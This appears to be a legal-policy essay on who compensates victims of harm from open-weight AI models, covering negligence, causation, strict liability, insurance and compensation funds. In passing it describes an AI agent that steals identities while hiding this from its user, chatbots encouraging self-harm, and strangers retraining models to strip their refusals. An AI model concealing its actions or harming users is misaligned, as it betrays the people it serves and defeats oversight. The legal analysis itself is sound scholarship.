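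Most open-weight models resemble cars more than anthrax, because nearly everyone who downloads them has a lawful purpose. The comparison with anthrax is stronger if the developer's own tests showed that the model could run an attack on critical infrastructure or help design a pathogen. *Stevens* applies most directly to a developer that lets a thief steal the weights of such a model. It would be odd if that developer owed the public a duty of care but one that deliberately gave the same weights to everyone did not. If a court accepts the duty, the attacker's crime should not defeat the claim. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a crime does not shield a defendant from liability if the defendant's conduct was negligent because it made such a crime likely.

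The developer may also blame someone who modified the model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, considered a case in which a terrorist starts a pandemic with help from a model that someone else had retrained to remove its refusals. They concluded that under the EU's draft AI Act the original developer would probably not be liable, even without an exemption for open source. Liability would fall on "the unknown person who tuned and released" the altered version. In practice, the victim would then have no identifiable person to sue.

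American negligence law doesn't have to produce that result, because a court can hold both the modifier and the original developer liable. Much depends on how predictable the modification was. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. It would be hard to justify holding the original developer liable for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. But a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee someone removing a published model's refusals, because strangers routinely do this.

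### What counts as carelessness

Courts consider expert opinion, statutes and industry practice when deciding what a reasonable developer would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if the developer violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, a court will often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Falling short of industry standards is also strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations is usually not enough on its own to clear a developer. Tse and colleagues' risk framework could become an industry standard for publishing model weights.

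In the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT, OpenAI argues in its defence that it tested the model before and after release and updated it based on the results. A publisher of model weights cannot update the copies people already have, so it would have to rely mainly on its testing before release.

A careful publisher would presumably test what the public could adapt the model to do. According to Ramakrishnan, a little retraining or additional software can make a model considerably more capable, so a test of the unaltered model may understate the danger. But people may discover the best ways of drawing out a model's abilities only after its release, and a jury should not blame a developer for failing to use a technique that nobody knew yet.

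The victim at least has a fair chance of obtaining evidence about the developer's conduct. The developer's test results and internal emails exist whether or not the model was free, and an American court can order the developer to hand them over. Raine's family alleges that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers. Emails recording similar objections would be just as damaging to a nonprofit laboratory.

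The decision to publish a model may itself be careless, but Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, doubts that courts would consider that question. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all. On this view, a developer that ran the usual tests and then published a very dangerous model would probably win the case.

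Ramakrishnan thinks courts can and do ask the broader question. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who excused a dangerous release by saying it could not reduce the risk would invite punitive damages.

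These cases show only that a court could find the release itself negligent. *Lance* concerned a drug that nobody should take, whereas a dangerous open-weight model may be useful to most of its users. A jury would have to weigh those benefits. Ramakrishnan argues that it may often be right to publish a model with strong hacking abilities, because doing so might help defenders more than attackers and lets independent researchers study the model. If the jury agrees, the patient's family gets nothing, even if it clearly shows that the model caused the death. Under strict liability, the family would not have to win this argument.

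### Inferring carelessness from what the model did

Ramakrishnan proposes what he calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine to make negligence easier to prove. Examples of such malfunctions are a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide or confirming a psychotic user's belief that his mother is plotting to kill him. The victim could use the model's behaviour as evidence that the developer was careless, without calling an expert to explain what went wrong. In the milder version, a jury could find negligence on this evidence but would not have to. In the stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

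The doctrine would apply to noncommercial releases because it belongs to negligence law. It would be most useful when an unmodified model behaves terribly in ordinary use. It would help little in the hospital case, because the model did what the attacker wanted. If someone has retrained the model, its bad behaviour is also much weaker evidence of the original developer's negligence. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

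A Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, would go further. It would make a developer liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil, who helped design the bill, gives the example of an AI agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and decides to steal people's identities, hiding what it is doing so that a careful user would not notice. As Weil describes it, the rule depends on what the model did, not on whether anyone sold it, so it could help victims of free models. It would not help the hospital patient's family, because the attacker intended the harm.

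### Which model, and whether care would have made a difference

To prove causation, the family must show that the attacker used this model and that proper care by the developer would have prevented the death.

When a model's weights are public, it is harder to prove which model an attacker used, because the developer has no log of what people do with downloaded copies. Victims may not even know that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank password has been stolen. If investigators recover the attacker's files, they may find several models. If three models were equally likely to have written the decisive code, the claim would ordinarily fail against all three developers, because the victim must show that a particular model was more likely than not the one used. This difficulty can make publishing weights legally safer for a developer than hosting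 the model.

The problem is smaller when the person harmed was also the user. The family of a teenager who died after long conversations with a downloaded model may have the computer, and the conversations may still be on it.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim even though the plaintiff could not identify which company had made the drug her mother took. The drug was DES, which was prescribed during pregnancy and later linked to cancer in daughters. The court held each defendant manufacturer liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

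*Sindell*'s market-share rule is a poor fit for AI models. The DES manufacturers all used the same formula, so their market shares were a reasonable measure of the risk each had created. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and an attacker might have used a closed model. Free models also have no sales to count. Download numbers are the nearest substitute, but they include downloads by students and hospitals as well as attackers. The victim would also have to prove that each developer had been careless.

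*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be more useful. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A victim could argue that a developer who published a dangerous model likewise removed the evidence needed to prove the claim. But the two had undoubtedly drowned in the motel's pool, and a court would have to go considerably further to make a developer prove that its model was not involved.

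If the family can identify the model, it still has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the death. Ramakrishnan discusses Weil's argument that this will often be difficult. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the family has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or not released it. This may be hard to establish because the inner workings of models are so poorly understood.

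Courts have often been lenient about proof of causation when the defendant was clearly negligent. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard and had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The captain did not try to rescue him, and the shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved him. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman became fatally ill after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, that is enough for a court to find that the negligence caused it.

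*Zuchowicz* could help the patient's family, but only after the family had shown which model the attacker used. In that case, nobody doubted which drug Mrs Zuchowicz had taken. The decision also came from a federal court interpreting Connecticut law, and courts in other states need not follow it.

If the family blames weak safeguards, a developer of published weights can also reply that the attacker would have removed stronger ones. Researchers are trying to develop safeguards that survive retraining, but Ramakrishnan notes that they have not yet succeeded. The family may therefore have to argue that the developer should not have published the model at all. That claim will succeed only if courts are willing to examine the decision to publish. Ramakrishnan expects that they will be, but Weil doubts it.

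The developer can also argue that the attacker would have used another free model if this one were unavailable. This argument becomes more plausible with every comparable release. But if courts accepted the argument without limit, several careless developers could all escape liability by pointing to one another's models. Under the reasoning in *Zuchowicz*, the developer would at least have to produce evidence that the attack would have happened anyway.

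### Losses that negligence covers

Companies can sue for negligence, so negligence claims cover some losses that the revised Directive leaves out. A grid operator could claim for turbines destroyed in an attack, and a hospital could claim for its damaged equipment.

But American courts rarely compensate people for financial losses that do not result from injury to them or damage to their property. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the people who had chartered the ship could not recover the money they lost while it was out of service. Factories forced to close when an attack shut down the grid would probably lose their claims against the developer for the same reason, even if the developer had plainly been negligent. A bank customer whose money a hacker stole might have the same problem.

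Ramakrishnan calls one group of these cases a "remedial black hole". If an AI agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer carelessly failed to test for fraud. A child traumatised by a chatbot's sexual messages may have no claim either, because courts allow negligence claims for emotional harm only in limited circumstances. Ramakrishnan proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them.

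*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) provides some support for this. New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. The bank knew, or should have known, that the employee might commit fraud. The comparison works better when an AI agent commits fraud without being told to than when a criminal downloads a model and tells it to steal.

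### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American law also imposes strict liability for some activities that remain seriously dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting or keeping wild animals. The defendant does not have to be a business that sells products. If courts treated publishing powerful models as one of these activities, victims would regain much of what they lose when strict product liability does not apply.

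In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argued for applying this doctrine to advanced AI in July, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Developers say that their models are becoming better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure remains even if everyone is careful. Under strict liability, judges and juries would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a rapidly changing field. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could be jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the full amount from either.

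This proposal is of limited use against free models because it does not cover the developer that publishes the weights. An attacker who runs a model at home is both its host and its user, but if the attacker rented computing power from a cloud company, the victim might be able to sue that company as the host. Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally concerned physical injury and property damage, so a court might not apply it to stolen data, though a death in a hospital would not raise that difficulty.

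A court would have to extend the doctrine to reach the original developer, and there are two main objections. One is that courts generally apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell or distribute them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case about guns, Oregon's Supreme Court explained that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from someone's improper use. If an attacker misuses published weights, the developer is in much the same position as a gun seller. The objection is less persuasive when an agent attacks another system without anyone telling it to, because the danger comes from the model itself.

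The other objection is that an activity may be too common to count as abnormally dangerous. The Restatement (Second) treats this as one of six factors, but the Restatement (Third) rules out strict liability if the activity is in "common usage". In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought frontier AI development might conceivably qualify as abnormally dangerous, partly because only a few companies did it, though they warned that courts are reluctant to add activities to that category. Ramakrishnan expects the argument to become harder to make as more developers build models with dangerous abilities. Free release speeds this up by making those abilities available to anyone with suitable hardware. A victim could reply that many people run such models but few organisations train and publish them, and a court would have to decide which activity was relevant.

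A legislature could override both objections by statute, but it would still have to decide which abilities were dangerous enough, and Ramakrishnan doubts that there is a clear line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems an obvious candidate, but one that finds weaknesses in complex software is useful to both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan thinks the sensible way to distinguish such models is to compare their risks with the reasons for releasing them, as a negligence court would do anyway.

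### A comparison with Germany

In Europe, someone harmed by an exempt model usually has to rely on national fault-based law. Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's life, body, health, freedom or property must pay for the resulting damage, even if they sold nothing. As in the United States, this rule generally does not cover purely financial loss.

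In a 1968 case about a contaminated poultry vaccine, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that once a claimant shows that a defective product caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. This could spare a victim much of the argument about the developer's testing and release decisions. But the court developed the rule for commercial manufacturers, and it is uncertain whether it would apply to a university or a hobbyist. The victim would still have to prove that the attacker had used the model.

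German law also protects donors, who are liable to the recipient of a gift only for intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence under section 521 of the Civil Code. If a court treated a free licence as a gift, a developer could rely on this rule against someone who had downloaded the model. The rule would not normally protect the developer against a patient injured in an attack, because the patient had received no gift.

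## Whether a successful claim would be paid

If the hospital patient's family wins, it gets a judgment, which is a right to collect money from the defendant. How much the family receives depends on what assets the defendant has, where they are, and whether an insurer will pay.

### Developers with few assets

A small nonprofit laboratory carelessly publishes a model, and attackers use it to disable several hospitals and a power grid. The courts award the victims $2 billion. The laboratory has $30 million and no insurance that applies. If the victims share the money in proportion to their losses, they receive

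$30 million ÷ $2,000 million = 0.015,

or 1.5 cents for each dollar they are owed. A family with an award of $1 million gets $15,000. American injury lawyers commonly keep about a third of what they recover, which would leave the family around $10,000. Even that is optimistic, because the laboratory will have spent some of its money on its defence, and lenders with a claim on particular assets come first.

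The revised Directive's ban on liability caps does not help victims when a laboratory lacks the money to pay them. The laboratory's directors and donors are not normally liable for its debts. Public universities can draw on more money, but many US states limit what victims can recover from public bodies.

A large company that gives its weights away is much better able to pay. Amazon, which publishes the open-weight model Ergo, made a profit of about $59 billion in 2024, so less than two weeks' profit would have covered the $2 billion. But victims would have to win against a company in the group that has the money, since a parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts. Large companies can also pay without full insurance. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books, and its insurance did not cover the whole sum, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s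 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

These figures affect how much the EU exemption costs victims. The exemption mainly protects universities, nonprofits and hobbyists, few of which could pay for a disaster. Abolishing it would therefore do little by itself for the victims of a $2 billion attack, unless the defendant were, most likely, a rich foundation or a state-funded laboratory, which might be able to pay. Abolition could make a real difference after a single death, because a laboratory with $30 million can pay one family $1 million in full.

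### Modifiers who cannot be found

If the defendant is a modifier known only by a username, the victims can ask a court to order the hosting site to disclose the account's email address and login records. But a careful modifier will have used a disposable address and hidden their location.

The revised Directive's time limits apply if the modifier supplied the altered model commercially, but not if a hobbyist released it for free. Victims have three years to sue, starting only once they know, or should know, which business is liable. But their right to compensation usually ends ten years after the altered model went on the market, even if nobody has identified the modifier.

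In the US, a missing modifier can also reduce what the victims collect from the original developer. Many states make a defendant pay only for its own share of the blame, and juries can often assign shares to people who are not in court. If a jury put 30% of the blame on the developer and 70% on the attacker and the modifier, even a very rich developer would owe only $600 million of the $2 billion. In states where each wrongdoer can be liable for the whole loss, the victims could collect the full $2 billion from the developer.

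Even if victims identify the person who modified the model, they may not recover much money. A hobbyist's home insurance sometimes covers injuries the hobbyist carelessly causes to others, but it typically pays at most a few hundred thousand dollars and does not cover intentional harm.

### Developers abroad

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.AI. These companies are easy to identify, and some could pay substantial damages. But a victim in Europe or the US has to persuade a local court that it has jurisdiction over the company, and then collect the damages from the company's assets.

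American courts may not have the power to hear a claim against a foreign developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey lost four fingers to a British company's metal-cutting machine. The US Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear his claim because the company had not directed its business at that state. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download could make a similar argument. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the same uncertainty when a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

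If the victims win at home, they may have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. The US and Germany have no treaty with China that requires this, although France and Italy do. Without a treaty, a Chinese court can enforce a foreign judgment if it is satisfied that the other country would enforce Chinese ones. In 2017, a Wuhan court enforced a California judgment on this basis in a dispute over a sale of shares. But Chinese courts can refuse to enforce a judgment that conflicts with China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and they can decline to enforce damages far above the actual loss. These grounds for refusal are much more likely to matter for a $2 billion award against one of China's leading AI companies than for a private dispute over shares.

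Victims have sometimes made Chinese manufacturers pay by putting pressure on their foreign business. American homeowners sued Taishan Gypsum over defective plasterboard that gave off corrosive gases. Taishan ignored an early judgment against it, and in 2014 a federal judge in Louisiana held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the US until it took part in the case. Taishan returned to court and in 2019 agreed to settle for $248 million. The same approach could work against an AI company that sells hosted access to its models abroad, since a US court can also intercept money that American customers owe the company. The approach would fail against a developer that only publishes weights and earns nothing in the victim's country.

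The victims could instead sue in China, where the courts clearly have power over the company and its assets. But they would have to prove their case under Chinese law, far from their witnesses.

For commercial products, the fallback rules in the revised Directive also let the victim claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU appointed in writing to handle certain tasks for it. If there is neither, the victim can claim from a business that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch. These rules work well for physical goods, but when a European downloads weights straight from a Chinese company's page, there may be no importer, and nobody stores or packages anything. The victim has a better chance with an authorised representative, if the company has appointed one, but the representative may be a small service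 firm that couldn't pay a large award either.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay claims that a small developer can't afford. American businesses and nonprofits usually buy general liability insurance, which pays when they are liable for injuring someone or damaging property. Insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from these policies.

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose wording many US insurers use, made new standard exclusions available. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The second removes cover for injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and finished work. The third leaves cover for injury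 and property damage in place. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as any machine-based system trained on data that can create content or responses. This definition includes practically every open-weight language model.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions. State regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to The Information, as cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. But insurers with approval do not have to use the exclusions. AIG, which obtained the option, said it had no current plans to use it. In July, Insurance Journal found that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would adopt them. By November,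 the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Some exclusions are broader than the standard forms. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted one for professional and directors' liability policies that bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A victim's lawyer suing over a published model has to mention AI in the complaint, and Allen points out that the mention alone could deprive the defendant of cover.

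An insurer may still pay under a policy that doesn't mention AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent" exposure. The paper compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds a small specialist market adding AI cover while other insurers remove it. It is based on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't measure what they would pay on a claim. Allen reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, which suggests that injury and property damage were among the few AI losses that ordinary liability policies still covered in late 2025. Two of the new ISO forms remove cover for those losses, so whether an insurer would pay for a hospital death may depend on when the developer last renewed its policy.

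Policies that don't mention AI are also an unreliable source of cover. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed addictive social media. A developer's insurer might likewise argue that publishing weights was a deliberate decision and not an accident of the kind the policy covers. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, however, argue that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyberattacks.

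That market is still very small compared with the losses in a disaster. The specialist insurer Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. If the laboratory in the example had a $50 million policy that applied, its victims would receive 4 cents on the dollar instead of 1.5. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and Semafor notes that the figure is disputed. With that much cover, the laboratory would pay 16.5 cents on the dollar. Sellers reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

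### Whether a noncommercial developer could buy cover

A university or established nonprofit probably already has a general liability policy, which may cover a free model if the insurer hasn't added an exclusion. Specialist AI cover would be harder to buy. The products Allen describes are aimed at businesses. Testudo sells to medium and large companies that use generative AI. AIUC requires customers to meet its own safety standard and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. That would be a considerable burden for a research group, and most hobbyists couldn't manage it. An AXA XL endorsement does cover companies that develop their own models, but it covers problems such as poisoned data and regulatory violations, not a patient's death.

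Free release also makes the risk less attractive to insurers. Allen observes that specialist cover is easier to write when the customer controls both the model and how people use it. A publisher of weights controls neither once people have downloaded them. Leung and colleagues point out that one flaw in a widely used model can cause losses for many policyholders at once. Insurance normally works because most customers do not have a claim in the same year. The losses could also continue for longer because corrections to published weights spread slowly.

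Insurance may also fail to cover harms that occur long after release, because some liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. A research group with three years of funding might stop paying premiums when its grant ends, but people can keep using its model weights for much longer.

Insurers can download a model with published weights and test it before setting a price, which they cannot do with a closed model that few outsiders may use. The broker Gallagher Re complained in June 2026 that restricted access to the strongest models left insurers pricing "uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer might therefore test and cover a free model with modest capabilities, up to a low limit. Cover for a model capable of disabling a power grid is much less likely, and a policy with a low limit would pay for little of the damage.

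### Compulsory insurance

Governments often require people to insure activities that endanger others. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every other state followed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the rules for nuclear power.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) supports a narrow insurance mandate that would cover only catastrophic losses. The mandate would encourage major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Trout would bar pure captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company). A captive gives victims little extra protection if its money comes from the same company that caused the disaster. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate, though AIUC did not fund the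 research.

The plan applies to a few large AI developers. If it were extended to every publisher of weights, a university that couldn't find insurance could not lawfully publish. If the law accepted a $50 million policy because insurers offered nothing bigger, the university could publish, but the victims in the example would still recover almost none of their losses. People who modify models anonymously would ignore the insurance requirement.

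EU law requires each member state to have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles, such as victims of hit-and-run drivers. Insurers usually finance this body through their customers' premiums. A similar body for AI could pay victims when no one knows who modified the model, but few AI developers buy insurance whose premiums could support it.

### Funds that pay without a solvent defendant

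Article 8(5) of the revised Directive invites member states to use or create compensation schemes for victims of defective products when nobody is liable under the Directive, or when the liable businesses are insolvent or no longer exist. The better reading is that this does not cover harm from a free model that the victim or an attacker ran directly. Although nobody is liable under the Directive for such harm, Article 2(2) excludes exempt software from the whole Directive, including Article 8(5). Article 8(5) does help when a company builds a free model into a commercial app and then goes bankrupt, because the Directive covers the app.

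This limit matters less than it seems. Recital 11 says that compensation schemes outside liability law are beyond the Directive's scope and that it should not prevent them. A member state could therefore create a fund for exempt models under its own law, without relying on Article 8(5). It would have to decide who pays, when and how much, and other industries have answered those questions in different ways:

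| Scheme | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8(5) schemes | Each member state decides, but preferably not taxpayers | A defective product harms someone, and nobody is liable or the liable businesses cannot pay | None in the Directive |
| US Price-Anderson Act | Operators of nuclear reactors | A nuclear accident for which someone is legally liable | About $16 billion per accident |
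| International oil-spill fund (1992 Fund) | Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea | A tanker spill for which the shipowner is not liable, cannot pay or owes less than the full damage | A little under $300 million per spill, including what the shipowner pays |
| US vaccine-injury programme | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease it prevents | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused the injury | $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering, with no limit on medical costs |

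#### Nuclear accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute to a second layer, which makes up most of the $16 billion available. The money covers whoever is legally liable, including a supplier. After a serious release of radiation, defendants lose most of their usual defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the cap on liability lets victims receive money quickly but does not limit the damage, which could exceed the cap. If it does, Congress has promised only to consider what further compensation to provide.

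This system could easily pay the $2 billion in the example. Allen reports an AI version, from a July 2026 study by AIUC and others, that would have about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A laboratory with $30 million cannot provide the first $500 million, so for free models the pool would have to start paying as soon as the developer's money ran out.

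The contributors would also have to be different. The US has only about a hundred commercial reactors, and the government knows where each one is, whereas anyone can publish a model and most publishers could not contribute much. The realistic contributors are large AI companies and businesses that earn money from running models, including cloud companies that rent out computers. Developers that keep their models closed would object to paying for disasters that other people's models caused.

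The law would also need a clear definition of an AI disaster. Allen cites as a warning the case of Merck, a drug company that lost about $1.4 billion in the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the dispute did not settle until January 2024. Families would face similar delays if a fund could dispute whether a state-backed attack counted as an AI disaster.

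#### Oil spills

The international oil-spill fund is probably the most useful precedent, because it is financed by companies that receive oil, not by those that cause the spills. A shipowner must pay first, up to a limit based on the ship's size, and must have insurance if the ship carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk as cargo. The fund covers losses above the shipowner's limit. An AI fund could similarly collect from companies that profit from free models rather than from the volunteers who publish them.

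The oil fund can also pay in two situations that defeat many claims over free models. The first is when a saboteur deliberately causes a spill, although the fund does not cover acts of war. The second is when nobody knows which ship was responsible, as long as the claimant proves that the oil came from a ship. An AI fund could similarly require the victim to prove that the attacker used an AI model, but not which one.

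However, an attack by AI is harder to recognise than oil from a tanker. A human hacker can shut down a hospital in much the same way, and investigators may not be able to tell from the logs who wrote the code. If the evidence rarely showed whether an AI was responsible, the fund would either reject many deserving victims or pay for all attacks of a certain kind. In the second case it would be a fund for victims of cyberattacks in general, and the argument for making AI companies finance it would be weaker.

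The ordinary limit is also low enough that claimants would receive only roughly 14 cents on the dollar in the $2 billion example. A supplementary fund, which some countries have joined, raises the total to about $1 billion per spill and would cover about half.

#### Vaccine injuries

The US vaccine programme has operated since 1988. If a person's injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, they do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. People must generally apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. A comparable list for AI might help a teenager whose computer contains months of conversations in which a model encouraged self-harm. It would not help the hospital patient, who never used the model and whose death could have had many causes.

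Free models also have no sale on which to charge the tax. A hosting site could charge for downloads instead. At 75 cents each, the 22 million downloads of "uncensored" models that ThreatDown counted in 30 days would have raised $16.5 million. But the charge would end free distribution, and people would share copies elsewhere to avoid it. A legislature would do better to collect the money from companies that sell services based on the models.

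Vaccines protect people who don't receive them as well as those who do, which helps justify a public scheme to compensate the few they injure. Tran questions whether governments could justify using public money to insure AI companies against risks they take for private gain. That objection is weaker when a university gives away a useful medical model and keeps none of the profits, and stronger when people want a model mainly because its safeguards are missing.

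### Whether funds make developers careless

If a fund pays the victims, developers may take fewer precautions. This problem, known as moral hazard, is a common objection to insurance, and the AIUC study cites evidence of it in the US government's backstop for terrorism insurance. The effect would be smaller for a laboratory that could lose at most $30 million, since liability already gives it only a limited incentive to take care. Replacing liability with a fund could substantially weaken that incentive for a large company that could pay the whole $2 billion.

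A fund can pay victims first without replacing liability, then take over their claims against a careless developer, as the oil fund can pursue a shipowner or anyone else responsible for a spill. The large company would still be liable for the full amount. The small laboratory could still lose everything it had, but the fund would cover the remaining $1.97 billion. The fund would have to prove negligence, as the victims would have, but it could afford experts and would learn from earlier cases. It would have no better chance than the victims of finding an anonymous modifier.

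Charging developers according to risk would give them a reason to be careful before publication. A developer with few assets may ignore damages it could never pay, but it would have to pay a levy before publishing. The developer of a small model that identifies diseased cassava leaves could owe nothing, while the developer of one that can break into well-defended networks could owe a great deal. Setting these charges would require good tests and someone to check the results. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study of cyber insurance Allen discusses, found that insurers competed on price and did little to enforce better security. A single public fund would not have to compete for customers, but politicians might press it to keep charges low.

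The fund could also require developers to bear part of each loss, as insurers do with deductibles. Trout lists this among the standard ways to control moral hazard, along with monitoring customers and refusing to cover those who ignore safety rules. Refusing to cover a reckless developer makes sense for insurance meant to protect that developer from lawsuits, but a victims' fund that did so would leave the injured without compensation. It would have to pay them anyway and then seek repayment from the developer.

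## Four worked cases: who would be compensated

The four cases below and the sums in them are invented. All the developers publish their weights in 2027, so the revised Directive covers any release that counts as commercial. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) confirms that the EU has no common rules on negligence. National laws differ, so the cases use German law as an example. The Institute is an independent nonprofit that says its earlier proposals influenced the Directive.

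### Case 1: a free model on a home computer

A nonprofit with $20 million in assets and no commercial aims publishes a model. A woman with epilepsy runs an unaltered copy on her own computer as a companion. Over several weeks the model urges her to stop taking her medicine. She stops and has a seizure on a staircase, and the fall paralyses her. Her losses, mostly the cost of lifelong care, come to $3 million.

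She has no strict-liability claim in the EU, because the nonprofit never placed the model on the market, and she almost certainly has none in the US. She therefore has to show that the nonprofit was careless. If it never tested how the model responds to people who mention an illness, that would be good evidence of carelessness. Her computer still holds the conversations, so there is little room for dispute about which model she used. If Choi is right about charitable immunity, the nonprofit can't defend itself simply by saying that it gave the model away.

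The nonprofit has better defences. She accepted a licence that disclaims all liability, and an American court would have to decide whether to enforce it against an injured user. A German court that treated the licence as a gift would hold the nonprofit liable only for gross negligence, and a missing test might not meet that standard. The nonprofit can also argue that she caused the injury herself by stopping her medicine, or that other things in her life led her to stop. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Raine case, alleging that the teenager had a pre-existing mental illness.

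If she wins, the nonprofit can pay her in full. If she loses, she bears whatever her health and disability cover doesn't.

### Case 2: the same model in a paid app

A company with $10 million in assets puts the same model, unaltered, into a companion app that costs $10 a month. A customer with epilepsy gets the same advice and suffers the same injury.

In the EU the company is probably strictly liable. Genuine services are outside the Directive, but the European Law Institute thinks a companion chatbot offered to consumers "would clearly qualify as a product". The customer decides whether and when to use the chatbot, types the prompts and is the first to judge the answers, so she is more like someone driving her own car than a passenger in a taxi. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this test. Even if it classed the app as a service, the company might be liable as the manufacturer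 of the software behind it. In *Veedfald* (2001), the court applied product liability to a defective fluid that one hospital had made for use in another hospital run by the same authority.

The company could argue that medical advice is information and not a product. The Institute would accept this argument only where software displays something that a person wrote. In its example, an AI system composes a recipe for a skin remedy and recommends leaving it on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. The operator is liable because the system generated the harmful instruction itself, and the same reasoning applies to the epilepsy advice. A notice in the app that it does not give medical advice wouldn't protect the company from liability either, because under the European Union's rules a warning can't make a defective product safe and no contract can exclude liability to the victim.

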